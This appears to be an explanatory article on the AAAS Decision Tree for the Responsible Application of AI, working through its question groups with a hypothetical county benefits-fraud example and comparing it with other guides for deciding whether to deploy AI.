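# The AAAS Decision Tree for the Responsible Application of Artificial Intelligence

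## What is the AAAS decision tree, and how was it made?

The Decision Tree for the Responsible Application of Artificial Intelligence is a flowchart of questions for people deciding whether to build or use an AI system. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the US membership society for scientists that publishes the journal *Science*, issued it in August 2023. It is intended for "practitioners", which includes hospital managers who buy diagnostic products as well as the engineers who design them. AAAS has no regulatory power, so use of the tree is voluntary.

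Hartman, Ong and colleagues (2025) describe the tree's purpose as helping practitioners with "identifying whether to develop or deploy AI solutions" in *Position*, a paper urging AI researchers to work closer to the places where people apply AI. Deploying a system means using it on real people or real decisions. The tree is part of responsible AI, a loose name for efforts to make the development and use of AI meet ethical, legal and social standards. According to Hartman and colleagues, much of the technical work in responsible AI concerns fairness, transparency and explainability. These are mostly properties of a system that somebody has already decided to build. The tree is also meant to help with that earlier decision, so not building the system has to be a possible answer. It starts with the problem and the possible solutions, then moves on to the data, the tool and the deployment.

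Hartman and colleagues contrast this with technological determinism, the belief that technology changes society regardless of what people want. Researchers who hold that belief tend to assume that AI is coming anyway and that its arrival is good. With the decision tree, practitioners instead have to start by asking whether AI is the right technology for the job.

The same paper makes two criticisms of responsible AI that help explain why anyone would want a tool like this. One is that the field has no stable definition and leaves unclear who is responsible, for what, and to whom. The other, taken from Sanderson and colleagues, is that high-level ethical principles already exist and the hard part is putting them into practice. Putting questions to the person making a particular choice partly addresses both criticisms, since it at least identifies who is supposed to think them through and when.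 Hartman and colleagues also insist that the tree is different from a checklist, because its users are supposed to treat responsible AI as a continuing conversation. That seems to be the intention, but a flowchart is still easy to go through once and file away.

The name may cause confusion because "decision tree" is also the name of a standard method in machine learning. Cafiero's *Decision trees* (2026) describes this kind of tree as a function that sorts cases into categories. Each interior node tests one attribute of the case, and the leaf at the end of the path holds the prediction. Cafiero compares this to the game of twenty questions. A bank's tree might test a borrower's income, then past defaults, and then predict whether the borrower will repay. The method splits a data set with the aim of producing "pure" subsets, whose members all belong to the same category.

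The AAAS tree shares little with a learned decision tree beyond its branching shape. People answer its questions by deliberating, and a path through it leads to a judgement about whether to go ahead. A data scientist can score a learned tree by comparing its predictions with known outcomes, but the AAAS tree has no set of correct answers to check against. The paper by Hartman and colleagues uses the term in both senses. It first mentions decision trees as an example of "white-box" models (models whose reasoning a person can follow) and later presents its own framework as a complement to the AAAS tree.

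### Why a scientific society

AAAS was working on the ethics of science long before it published the decision tree. An AAAS web page archived in 2014, *Scientific Responsibility, Human Rights & Law Program*, describes the programme's field as ethical, legal and human rights issues in the "conduct and application of science and technology". Conduct means how researchers behave in their own work, and application, a word also used in the tree's title, means how other people use the results. A decision about using AI in a hospital or a welfare office is therefore a matter of application.

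The programme's activities that year had no obvious connection to AI. They included images showing development in a military zone in Sri Lanka, an event on stress in a series about neuroscience and society, and a meeting to mark five years of the AAAS Science and Human Rights Coalition. In the Sri Lankan case, technology helped people investigate human rights. The society's later work on AI kept this interest in how technology could help, alongside the concern about harm.

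*A Human Rights Framework for AI Research Worthy of Public Trust*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, makes a general case for scientists taking on this kind of responsibility. It argues that researchers have to protect people's rights actively. Security and privacy measures protect data, but they do not settle the ethical and social implications of, for example, training an AI to model how groups behave from their health and social records. They also do not prevent misuse by people who have permission to see the data. The article traces the view that respect for human rights demands more than data security back to at least 1964, when the World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki and recognised each person's right to decide whether to take part in a medical experiment. The argument is not about AAAS and is not evidence of the society's motives, but it shows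 why scientists, who have followed rules about human subjects for decades, might see such a guide as a normal part of their work.

### The work on AI before the tree

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Enrique Piracés Participates in AAAS International Human Rights Day Forum* (2020), AAAS spent that year exploring the effects of AI on society and the responsibilities of developers and policymakers. On 10 December, International Human Rights Day, it held a half-hour online forum on responsible AI. Jessica Wyndham of AAAS took part with Enrique Piracés, who directed the technology programme at Carnegie Mellon's human rights centre, and Megan Price, a research fellow there.

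The three speakers spent much of the conversation on AI that might help people. Carnegie Mellon's notice lists early warning systems that estimate the likelihood of abuse, image recognition that could help identify and process refugees seeking asylum more quickly, and software that scans websites and newsfeeds for human trafficking operations and alerts the authorities. The speakers also considered how AI could undermine human rights and how to prevent violations. The notice doesn't describe specific risks, but the examples suggest some. A system that identifies refugees also holds a record of who they are, and how much it helps them depends a good deal on who else can see that record. A false alarm from the trafficking software can send police to someone's home. A good purpose therefore doesn't settle whether to deploy a system, which is the decision the tree was later designed to guide.

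AAAS's next piece of work, a 2021 report called *Artificial Intelligence and COVID-19: Applications and Impact Assessment*, dealt more directly with harm. *New Report Highlights Artificial Intelligence and COVID-19*, a summary from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), describes its three parts. The first surveyed the AI applications that people had used or suggested against the pandemic and classified them by field of use. The second surveyed existing ethical frameworks for medical AI and the human rights principles that bear on a pandemic. The third covered applications that raised significant ethical and human rights concerns, especially those whose harms or burdens were large and fell more heavily on marginalised and vulnerable populations than on other groups. AAAS examined these applications' algorithms and data, the social setting in which people developed and used them,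 and the particular rights at stake.

ASME's summary is unclear about what the report found on vulnerable groups. ASME writes that the report identified sorting and surveillance as two areas where AI had served "to aid marginalized and vulnerable populations", but its own outline describes the third part as covering applications that raise concerns for those populations. The outline is probably the better guide. Surveillance doesn't usually benefit the people being watched, and "sorting" in a pandemic presumably means something like triage, where staff decide which patients to treat first and a skewed algorithm could push some groups down the queue. ASME gives no figures for how often this happened or whom it hurt, so the safe reading is that AAAS flagged two areas of concern, not that it measured any harm.

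AAAS intended its COVID-19 report for three audiences: the people affected by these technologies, AI developers and researchers, and the policymakers and health professionals "who determine whether and how these tools are deployed". The last group is close to what the tree calls practitioners. The report went from algorithms and data to social context and rights, and the tree covers similar ground in its questions about the data, the tool and the deployment. However, no available account of the tree describes it as growing out of the report, and plenty of other guidance on AI ethics covers the same topics, so the report is best treated as earlier work by the same organisation.

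### Who made it, and when

Hartman and colleagues credit the tree to AAAS's "Center for Scientific Responsibility" and name no individual author. A bibliographic record shows that AAAS had a Center for Scientific Responsibility and Justice in January 2023, some months before the tree came out. The two are very likely the same unit, with the name shortened in the citation or changed later. The centre may also be the successor to the programme on the 2014 page, but this is a guess based on their similar names and subjects.

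The tree was probably published in August 2023, though Hartman and colleagues list it as undated. Harsha Srivatsa's *A Decision Tree for Responsible AI Implementation*, an article for people who build AI products, links to the PDF in a folder of the AAAS website labelled August 2023. Pascal's *Having ChatGPT analyze the Decision Tree*, a post in a newsletter of conversations with chatbots, links to a copy on LinkedIn. That link contains a long number that, read as a computer timestamp, gives 12 August 2023. If that reading is right, the document was circulating by then. A folder label normally records when a file was uploaded, so the tree could have been released elsewhere earlier, but there is no evidence that it was.

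Much less information is available about the people behind the tree. Pascal had ChatGPT-4 summarise the PDF, and the summary mentions that the document acknowledges "various contributors" and offers resources for further reading, but it names no contributors. The summary is also weak evidence for finer details, because the chatbot was working from extracted chunks of the file. The document's own acknowledgements are the place to look for advisers. Appearing at the 2020 AAAS forum is not evidence that Wyndham, Piracés or Price advised on the tree, and Carnegie Mellon's notice predates the tree by more than two and a half years.

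Hartman and colleagues, Srivatsa, and Pascal also don't mention a sponsor, a public consultation, or a trial in which practitioners used draft questions on a real project, though the decision tree may have had any of these. They matter because a tool like this depends heavily on who helped make it. Lawyers, engineers and people affected by AI systems would each be likely to notice different omissions. A trial would have shown whether a busy manager understands the questions as their writers intended.

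## What does the tree ask, and how would someone use it?

The tree's questions come in four groups. Srivatsa's *A Decision Tree for Responsible AI Implementation* lists them as "Consider Your Solutions", "Consider the Data", "Consider the Tool Itself" and "Consider the Deployment", with about a line on each. The ChatGPT-4 summary that Pascal published adds some detail. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither reproduces the questions word for word or shows the branches, so it's unclear whether a particular "no" or "don't know" means stop, go back, or carry on with safeguards. Readers can usually infer a sensible consequence from a question's purpose, but AAAS's tree may specify a different one.

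To illustrate the tree's questions, suppose a county is considering software that flags benefit claims for possible fraud. The county receives 10,000 claims a year, of which 200 (2%) are fraudulent. The software flags 160 (80%) of the fraudulent claims and misses the other 40. It also wrongly flags 490 (5%) of the 9,800 honest claims. Caseworkers therefore receive 650 flagged claims, about a quarter of which are fraudulent.

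### The solution

Practitioners begin by identifying the stakeholders, meaning everyone who uses the system, is affected by it or has a legitimate interest in it. In the county, these include claimants, caseworkers, fraud investigators and the charities that help people fill in the forms. Practitioners then plan how these people will take part. Partnership on AI's *Making AI Inclusive* supports doing this first, saying that teams should not wait until much of the development is over to plan participation. By then the county would have signed a contract, and claimants could comment on little except the wording of the letters.

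It is less clear how much say they should get. The *Stakeholder Engagement Process Activity Booklet*, published on the UK government's website, distinguishes several degrees of participation. At the lowest, organisers only inform people of decisions, so a county that posts a newsletter to claimants could truthfully report that it had "engaged" them. When organisers consult people, they choose the topics in advance and take people's views into account. Neither Srivatsa nor Pascal's chatbot gives a minimum that AAAS would accept, so the county has to use its own judgement at this early point.

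The next task is to define the problem. "We need fraud detection software" doesn't define one, because it names a product. The county may be losing money to organised fraud or to honest mistakes on a confusing form, or it may have a backlog that stops staff from checking anything. Software that looks for fraud helps with only some of these. Hartman and colleagues argue that doctors, engineers and computer scientists learn to frame problems in technical terms, and that the social and political parts tend to drop out. Those parts are then also missing from the data and the measures of success.

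The county waits until then to decide whether AI suits the problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology's guide for public agencies, *To AI or Not to AI* (2025), also starts with an agency's priority problems. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), too many US state leaders plan how to implement AI before deciding whether a system is appropriate at all.

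There is a fair case for the invented software, because staff would check 650 claims to find 160 fraudulent ones, rather than the 8,000 they would have to check at random. But a simple rule, such as matching declared income against payroll records, would be a better comparison than random checking. If the rule finds nearly as much fraud, AI has no clear advantage and it makes sense to stop. The tree comes closest here to making the decision for the user. If the county doesn't know how much fraud it has or of what kind, it should go back and find out. An audit of 1,000 randomly chosen claims would turn up about 20 fraudulent ones at the assumed rate, enough to see roughly how people are committing fraud.

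### The data

The second group covers the training data, the examples the software learns from. In Srivatsa's summary, practitioners assess whether the data apply to the task and are representative, and whether the people who gathered them acted ethically and protected privacy.

Suppose the vendor trained its software on claims from another state, under different benefit rules. A pattern that pointed to fraud there, such as two households at one address, may be legal in the county. The data would then be irrelevant, no matter how many records it included. Data can also become outdated when the rules change, and Srivatsa's adapted version of the tree includes a check on whether data will stay relevant across time and contexts.

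Data can include enough records from each group and still be unrepresentative. The county's records show only the fraud that investigators found, which depends on where they looked. Say that two groups commit fraud at the same 2% rate, but investigators checked 10% of group A's claims and 20% of group B's. If they found all the fraud in the claims they checked, the records would show fraud in 0.2% of group A's claims and 0.4% of group B's. Software trained on those records would rate group B as twice as risky. Its flags would then send investigators back to group B, and their findings would seem to confirm the pattern. The same thing happens when developers train crime prediction software on records of discriminatory policing.

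More data will not necessarily help. If the county collects extra records on group B to fill a gap, it increases surveillance of the people it was trying to treat fairly.

Ethical data collection is difficult for a benefits office. The AAAS document covers the rights of human subjects in data collection, according to the chatbot's summary, and Srivatsa lists informed consent among the tree's principles. A claimant who needs benefits to pay the rent isn't really free to refuse to hand over bank statements, so the county would have to justify its use of the data with something other than a signed consent form.

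These failures call for different responses. If the data are irrelevant or unrepresentative, the county can ask for a system trained on better data. If somebody gathered the data unethically, a larger sample doesn't fix the problem, and the county should do without the data or drop the system if it can't work without them. "Don't know" is likely to be a common answer, since vendors often keep their training data secret. The county could still test the software on its own past claims, but it wouldn't learn how the vendor got its records.

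### The tool itself

Practitioners use the third group to examine how the developers built and tested the system, and whether it is reliable in the setting where people will use it. Srivatsa's account of this group is very brief, but the county's figures show why the setting matters.

The vendor might have tested its software on a file in which half the claims were fraudulent, perhaps because a balanced file is convenient for training. If the software caught 80% of the fraud and wrongly flagged 5% of the honest claims, as it does in the county, 94% of its flags would have been correct. In the county only 25% are correct, because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false flags. Quoting the 94% to the county would therefore be accurate but badly misleading.

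Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because the software classifies 94.7% of the county's claims correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would get 98% right. Hartman and colleagues recommend measures of success that fit the application, in addition to standard benchmarks. For the county, these would include the number of flags staff have to check for each real fraud (about four) and the rate of false flags in each group of claimants.

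If nobody has tested the software in conditions like the county's, the natural next step is to test it there. The county could run it in the background on new claims for some months while staff handle the claims as usual, then compare its flags with the outcomes. No one would lose a payment because of a flag, though the software would still process people's records.

A trial of 2,000 claims would include about 400 from a group that makes a fifth of all claims. If the true false-flag rate in that group were 9%, the county would expect to measure it to within about three percentage points. But only about eight of those 400 claims would be fraudulent, far too few to measure how well the software catches fraud in that group. The county would have to run a longer trial or accept "don't know" as the answer. Neither account of the tree gives a pass mark, so the county would have to decide whether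 one correct flag in four is good enough.

### The deployment

The last set of questions covers how the software could affect real claimants once it is in use. Practitioners look for foreseeable harm, including harm that affects some groups more than others, and plan how to monitor the system.

The harm of a false flag depends largely on what the county does next. The 490 honest claimants may never notice if payments continue while a caseworker looks at the file, but some will miss their rent if the county stops payments until they prove their innocence. So the county has to evaluate the procedure along with the software, and changing the procedure may do more good than improving the software.

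Assessing disproportionate impact requires a closer look at who receives the false flags. Suppose group A makes 8,000 of the claims and group B makes 2,000. The two groups have the same fraud rate, and the software is equally likely to catch a fraudulent claim from either, but it wrongly flags 4% of group A's honest claims and 9% of group B's.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
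| Fraudulent claims | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Fraudulent claims caught | 128 | 32 | 160 |
| Honest claims | 7,840 | 1,960 | 9,800 |
| False-flag rate | 4% | 9% | 5% |
| False flags | 314 | 176 | 490 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 29% | 15% | 25% |

Group B makes 20% of the claims but receives 36% of the false flags. An honest claim from group B is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one from group A. Higher fraud in group B can't explain this, because the two groups have the same fraud rate. A county that looked only at the overall false-flag rate of 5% would miss the difference.

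The AAAS document lists traits by which to look for such differences. For Pascal, ChatGPT-4 picked out race, ethnicity, disability status, geographic location and immigration status. The last two are useful reminders, because a county might well check race and forget that rural claimants have less complete records. The county may also lack the data for some of these checks. If the claim form doesn't ask about disability, staff can't calculate a false-flag rate for disabled people, but the software may still detect disability through, for example, a pattern of medical payments.

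Even if false flags were equally common in every group, the county would still have to consider how much harm they do to each one. The document is concerned with marginalised and vulnerable populations, and the same two-week delay does more damage to someone with no savings than to someone with a month's pay in the bank.

The only hint about branches in this part of the tree comes from the chatbot's summary, which says the document mentions "unacceptable risk" and "high risk". The European Union's AI rules also use these terms, banning systems with unacceptable risk and putting extra duties on high-risk ones. If AAAS uses the terms in the same way, an unacceptable risk means stop and a high risk means proceed only with safeguards. *Evaluating the Risk of AI Systems to Human Rights* (2021), from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), criticized this kind of tiering, calling it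 alarming that the European Commission planned to limit robust oversight and safeguards to high-risk systems. A county that mistakenly put its software in a lower tier might skip the checks that would have revealed the error.

After launch, the county must still monitor and audit the software regularly. Errors can otherwise go unnoticed, as they did at Michigan's unemployment agency, which used a fraud detection system called MiDAS for more than two years before realising that over 90% of its flags were false. Staff who follow up every flag will discover false ones fairly quickly, as long as somebody counts them, but missed fraud is much harder to find. The 40 fraudulent claims that the software misses are among 9,350 unflagged ones, so an audit of 500 unflagged claims would find about two.

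### When the software limits someone's rights

The human rights part of the tree is the most distinctive, and the second-hand accounts are least clear about it. According to ChatGPT-4's response to Pascal, the document calls for proportionate limitations "on AI systems", which should be time-bound and subject to oversight in which stakeholders have a say. This is an odd requirement, because people usually put such conditions on limiting human rights, not on restricting machines. Srivatsa's adapted version of the tree also has a step on limitations of fundamental rights at the deployment stage. The chatbot probably garbled a passage about rights, though only AAAS's own wording can confirm this.

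Human rights law has a standard way of reasoning about such limits. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* describes how it applies to governments that interfere with privacy. The interference has to be legal, necessary and proportionate, which roughly means that a law permits it, no less intrusive method would do, and the intrusion isn't excessive for what it achieves. The government must also let an independent body oversee it, give people a way to seek redress, and keep officials from using the measure arbitrarily or against particular groups. The county's software raises these concerns. The legal scholar Yuval Shany warns in a white paper that governments' reliance on AI profiling could seriously harm people's enjoyment of the rights to privacy and non-discrimination.

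Suppose the software reads every claimant's bank transactions. The county would be limiting the right to privacy across all 10,000 claims in order to catch 160 fraudulent ones. Before deciding whether that is worth it, the county has to ask how many more cases the bank data help it catch. If a version that used only payroll records would catch 150, the bank data add ten, or one for every 1,000 claims whose accounts are opened. The question of proportionality is then whether catching ten more cases, rather than 160, justifies the intrusion.

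If the county authorises the software for a year, its use ends unless somebody makes the case for it again, with a year of real figures. Without an end date, the software stays in use unless objectors make the case for switching it off, and claimants who are wrongly flagged are rarely in a good position to do that.

Oversight works in a similar way, and stakeholders' part in it matters because they know things the county doesn't. For example, a claimant can report that the letter about a flag arrived after the deadline for answering it. But "having a say" could mean a seat on a panel that can suspend the software, or an annual survey. It's unclear from the chatbot's summary which one AAAS means.

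All this differs from asking only whether total benefits exceed total harms. If each fraud caught saves $3,000 and each false flag costs $500 in staff time and hardship (both invented values), the county's figures give benefits of $480,000 and harms of $245,000, so the software passes easily. If it instead wrongly flagged 5% of honest claims in both groups, group B would receive 98 false flags rather than 176, but the overall number would still be 490 and the total benefits and harms wouldn't change. A simple total therefore can't distinguish a system that treats the groups alike from one that puts more than twice the burden on honest people in group B. It also doesn't show that the savings go to the county while the hardship falls on people who did nothing wrong.

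A defender of adding up could answer that the county did the sum badly and should count harm to poorer claimants more heavily. That would help with the distribution, but it wouldn't remove the other difference, that a large enough saving can still outweigh any harm to a few people. If each fraud caught saved $30,000, the total benefit would far exceed the harm, but the bank data would be no more necessary than before. ECNL holds that people's fundamental rights must come before other interests. Proportionality is less absolute, since it compares the intrusion with the aim, which can be serious. Money lost to fraud is money the county can't pay to other claimants, and Shany accepts that better services through AI could raise the level of human rights protection.

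It also helps to raise rights by name, because people asked only about risks may overlook them. ECNL cites research by the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights in which interviewees, when asked about the general risks of using AI, did not always put fundamental rights among the main ones. They named risks ranging from inaccuracy to bias and business risks. A county manager filling in a form headed "risks" might list only the vendor's possible bankruptcy. One way to be more thorough is a human rights assessment, a structured study of how an activity may affect recognised rights and what to do about it. Doing one takes some learning. The symposium recorded in the National Academies' *Issues at the Intersection of Engineering and Human Rights* (2025) gave participants a tutorial on assessing AI before they tried an exercise.

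### What the county still has to decide

Suppose the county has reached the deployment questions. It has a real fraud problem that simple rules don't solve, its data are acceptable, and a trial has produced the figures in the table. The questions have revealed the gap between the groups, and it is hard to see how anyone could answer them honestly and then launch the software unchanged. But the known parts of the tree don't specify how large a gap is tolerable, and the county could respond in several ways.

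The county could ask the vendor to lower group B's false-flag rate to 4%, which would spare about 98 honest claims a year. If the vendor does this by making the software read group B's records more accurately, everyone gains. If the vendor instead requires stronger evidence to flag a claim from group B, the software will probably miss more of that group's fraud, and the county will be treating people differently because of their group, which may itself be unlawful. Requiring stronger evidence for everyone avoids this unequal treatment but catches less fraud overall. The county could also leave the software unchanged and guarantee that a caseworker confirms fraud before any payment stops. Group B would still get more than its share of flags, but each flag would do less harm.

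Reasonable officials could choose any of these options or abandon the project. The choice depends on how much an undetected fraud matters compared with accusing an honest person, and on whether group B's claimants, when consulted, would accept the remaining gap. Two counties with the same software and figures could answer every question in good faith and reach different decisions.

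## Who has taken up the tree, and is there evidence that it works?

There is no public record of a hospital, government agency or company using the AAAS tree to make a real decision. Some may have done so privately, since organisations seldom announce that they considered an AI system and rejected it. The known responses to the tree are one research paper, one practitioner's adaptation and one blog post.

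The only scholarly work known to cite the tree is a paper that Hartman and colleagues presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, though medical and policy journals may contain others. Hartman and colleagues propose a three-stage approach for AI researchers as a complement to the tree. Researchers first assemble a team that includes people from outside academia and plan studies around the people their work will affect. They then agree on ethical commitments and measures of success that suit the application. Finally, they test the system in stages, using digital testbeds where they can look for hazards and make changes.

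Hartman and colleagues credit the tree with getting teams to consider early on whether AI is the right technology. That fills a gap in their own approach, because a team that has already formed and planned its studies is less likely to conclude that it shouldn't build anything. They recommend the tree but don't report trying it or discuss its individual questions, so their citation isn't evidence that the tree works.

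Like the AAAS tree, the design phase in *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (2024), a workbook for project teams, starts with whether an AI tool is the right solution, given the technology already in place, users' needs, and the available data and staff. In 2025, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) still complained of a "dearth of guidance" on whether to use AI at all.

Srivatsa's adaptation, *A Decision Tree for Responsible AI Implementation*, combines the tree with "helpful, honest and harmless", three aims that the AI company Anthropic sets for its models. It adds a fifth phase, in which organisations monitor the system after launch, collect feedback and update it. It also expands the part on the tool with steps such as building in ethical guidelines and reducing invented facts. A hospital manager buying a model couldn't take most of these steps, which are jobs for the company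 that trains it. Srivatsa suggests uses in healthcare, finance and education but gives no example of an organisation following the adapted version.

Pascal also asked ChatGPT-4 to list what the tree leaves out, but the chatbot was given only extracts, so its list is no basis for criticising AAAS.

No known course teaches the AAAS tree either. A search for the tree by name can turn up an online guide from Idaho, but that guide reproduces Oregon State University Ecampus' *AI Decision Tree*, an unrelated flowchart for people deciding whether to use AI in course development, research and other work.

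### Is it more than a checklist?

Hartman and colleagues contrast the tree's continuing conversation with a "one-and-done" checklist, which they say oversimplifies and removes context. The tree is harder to distinguish from a checklist than their own approach is, because AAAS had to write its questions without knowing which systems people would apply them to.

The branches help a little, because one answer can end the process or send the team back. With a checklist, a team can tick nineteen of the twenty boxes and feel nearly finished, even if the unticked box is whether AI suits the problem. But branches can also treat different uses alike. The flowchart from Oregon State University Ecampus requires anyone who thinks a tool could provide biased or inaccurate information to pause and seek consultation. Practically any chatbot could, so a teacher who wants quiz questions gets the same instruction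 as one who wants medical advice for students, and any useful thinking about the difference is left to the consultation.

Open questions bring in more context. "Whom could this harm?" has different answers in a school and in a hospital, and the people answering supply the details. But a checklist can also contain open questions. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist as questions for organisations to consider, a description that also fits the AAAS tree.

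The claim about a continuing conversation therefore depends on whether people come back to the questions. Srivatsa says the tree encourages them to reassess, but a busy manager can easily ignore that. CDT builds reassessment into its process, so agencies decide again after testing a system and while monitoring it, and each approval counts only as "yes, for now". *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) suggests keeping a register of the main risks and reviewing the safeguards every quarter or year. It warns that a single assessment can falsely appear to be "a timeless and authoritative statement of the truth". A practitioner who returned to the AAAS tree on a similar schedule would be having roughly the conversation that Hartman and colleagues describe, rather than filling it in once as a checklist to get a purchase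 approved.

### How other guides handle the same decision

CDT's guide for public agencies has four steps. An agency identifies a problem worth solving, lists possible solutions, checks whether AI is viable before comparing it with the alternatives, and publishes its reasoning. The viability check covers the evidence that the system works for this use, the quality of the data, the agency's readiness to run the system, and the risks. CDT also suggests alternatives to AI, which for fraud include rule-based checks, software that makes human review easier, and two-factor authentication to stop people using someone else's identity. A mixed group of senior officials, such as the chief AI officer, the general counsel and programme directors, makes the decision in consultation with the public.

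CDT also lists "red flags" that should halt work, at least until the agency has done more research. They include weak evidence that the system works, a lack of staff who can question the vendor, and a failure to consult the people affected. A vendor's refusal to answer a question, even to protect trade secrets, is also a red flag. CDT thus gives buyers a clear response when the answer to a question is "don't know", which the known parts of the AAAS tree lack.

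TechTonic Justice's *Decision Guide for Considering AI Use* (2025), for non-profits and government agencies, is stricter. It rejects some uses of AI as illegitimate, including cutting public benefits, accusing low-income people of fraud and deciding who is eligible for services. An agency that followed it would drop the county's fraud software at the outset, regardless of its error rates.

TechTonic Justice says that these uses have failed repeatedly but doesn't cite cases in the guide. CDT describes one from the COVID-19 pandemic, when California's employment department bought an AI system to detect fraudulent benefit claims. This led to the invalidation of 1.1 million claims, more than half of them legitimate. A flat ban doesn't rely on honest answers from officials under pressure to save money. However, staff also wrongly accuse people without AI, and a ban would exclude even a system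 that did so less often.

TechTonic Justice also wants staff and affected communities to have a formal role in which they can "decide whether to support the AI use or not", but it doesn't say whether the organisation using the AI has to stop if they refuse. It says the organisation must also remain able to do the same job without AI, in case the system fails or somebody needs to deal with a person. Otherwise, after launch, an agency might lose the staff who know how to do the work.

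A human rights assessment starts from possible harm to people. The National Academies' *How to Conduct a Human Rights Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the method that Betsy Popken of the University of California, Berkeley, and Lindsey Andersen of BSR (Business for Social Responsibility) taught. Assessors pick out the rights at risk from a long list. They rate each risk by how many people it could affect, how serious the harm would be, and whether a remedy could restore people to their earlier position. They then rank the risks by severity and likelihood and recommend ways to avoid or reduce them.

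Andersen's example was a tool for recognising celebrities in images and video, which Google Cloud introduced in 2019. BSR assessed the tool during development, and Google then limited it to professionally filmed media, let celebrities opt out and set up a process for screening customers. This is better evidence than anyone has for the AAAS tree, since it connects an assessment to specific changes in a product. But the account comes from the assessors, and it doesn't show whether any finding would have led Google to drop the tool.

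The symposium also showed how much the results can depend on the assessors. Groups of about five people assessed the same scenario, in which a journalist uses a large language model to report on COVID-19. One group judged that harm from incorrect health information could rarely be remedied, while another thought it might be. A participant said that differing opinions within the group made a balanced evaluation difficult. The participants were new to the method, but many users of the AAAS tree would be beginners too.

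| | Who decides | Non-AI options | What can stop a project | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS tree | The practitioner, with stakeholders taking part | Considered before the data and the tool | Unclear, because the available accounts don't show the branches | No known requirement |
| CDT | Senior officials from several fields, after consultation | Compared directly with AI | Red flags, including a vendor's refusal to answer | The problem, the alternatives and the reasons for the choice |
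| TechTonic Justice | The organisation, with a formal role for staff and communities | Compared with AI, then kept as a fallback | An illegitimate use | Results against the goals, and shortcomings |
| Human rights assessment | The organisation, on the assessors' advice | Not a separate step | No fixed threshold | How the organisation identifies and deals with effects on rights |

CDT's guide is the closest to the AAAS tree and gives more help with comparing alternatives and explaining the decision. But it is written for public agencies and requires staffing that a small clinic or charity may not have.

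### Evidence that such tools work

Nobody is known to have evaluated the AAAS tree, which is normal for responsible AI tools. Kuehnert and colleagues searched Google Scholar and Scopus and took the top 100 papers for each combination of search terms, which gave them 1,313 distinct papers. After removing those that were irrelevant, too vague, too narrow or inaccessible, they had 226 tools. They then looked for any sign that the makers had checked whether a tool was usable or effective, counting even a hypothetical case study.

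Only 82 of the tools (36.3%) met this low standard. Kuehnert and colleagues count 151 unvalidated tools, which can't be right because the total would be 233. Their percentage for this group, 63.7%, corresponds to 144 tools, so 151 is probably an error.

The 36.3% overstates how many tools have been shown to work, because a made-up case can illustrate how to use a tool but can't show that it improves anyone's decisions. Model Cards, which are short documents about a model's intended use and performance, came with two hypothetical cases. Later research found that the cards' emphasis on accuracy led people to overlook other harms. But a tool without validation may still be good, since some makers consulted experts or affected groups, and the review didn't count later tests by other people.

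Validated tools are especially scarce for the decision that the AAAS tree is meant to guide. Only 17.1% cover the stage at which people ask whether AI would improve on what they already do, while 59.8% cover statistical modelling. Most of the validated tools (78%) address the work of developers, compared with 18.3% for organisational leaders and 9.8% for affected communities.

Decision tools like this can be tested. *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice* (2020) describes a test of RESOLVEDD, a decision strategy from business ethics, in AI design. For the AAAS tree, researchers could give teams a mix of sound and flawed AI proposals and have half the teams use the tree while the others followed their usual procedure. They would have to count both the flawed proposals that teams caught and the sound ones they wrongly rejected, because a tool that led teams to reject every proposal would catch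 every flawed one. If the tree raised the share of flawed proposals caught from 50% to 70%, the researchers would need about 90 independent judgements in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

### Would a voluntary tool change anything?

Good questions may make little difference if an organisation already wants to go ahead. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) discuss this objection in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, citing Hagendorff's argument that companies often follow an economic logic and that engineers have neither a systematic education in ethics nor the power to raise concerns. On this view, a company may promote its ethical principles mainly to win customers' trust. A manager who wants a product could use the AAAS tree for the same purpose, giving favourable answers throughout and then pointing to the completed tree when anyone objects. Kuehnert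 and colleagues also worry that unvalidated tools create "a false sense of assurance".

Schiff and colleagues accept that this may be true of some organisations but prefer a more charitable view. People within an organisation have competing preferences, and its motives usually mix real ethical concern with money and image. Someone who already doubts a project can use the tree to raise questions in the name of a respected scientific society, which colleagues may find harder to dismiss than a private misgiving. The tree could also help a well-meaning manager who has never thought to compare AI with a cheaper rule.

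This is a plausible defence, but it only works if the person asking has some influence. Schiff and colleagues describe a "many hands" problem, in which engineers expect managers or liability officers to deal with social questions, while ethicists may give advice without having any real influence over the decision. Allison-Hope and colleagues argue that company culture has to allow for "getting to no" as well as "getting to yes". Four of the five worked at Google, so they know the problem from inside a large developer. They present this change as an aspiration and don't claim that any company already works this way.

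Outside rules can supply some of the missing incentive. According to CDT, Virginia requires its agencies to determine that AI is the best of several solutions they considered, and California's guidance on buying generative AI calls for research into the problem and the options. Agencies in both states must already do much of this thinking, and the AAAS tree could help them do it properly. The objection about incentives is much stronger for a private company that has a product to launch and no such duty.

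### Systems built by another company

The tree's questions about training data and testing fit a system trained for one purpose. Many organisations now use a general-purpose model, which another company trained for a wide range of tasks, or an agent, which uses such a model to carry out a job over many steps. Allison-Hope and colleagues point out that the developer of an AI system knows more about how it was trained, while the company deploying it knows more about its inputs and outputs. A hospital using a general-purpose model can therefore answer the tree's questions about the problem, the stakeholders and the deployment, but will struggle with those about the training data.

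CDT tells agencies considering a pretrained model to ask how relevant the vendor's data are to their context, and to treat it as a red flag if the vendor won't say. An agency that applied this rule strictly would have to reject many leading models, because their developers disclose little about the training data. CDT probably doesn't intend that, since it includes generative AI chatbots among the solutions agencies might consider.

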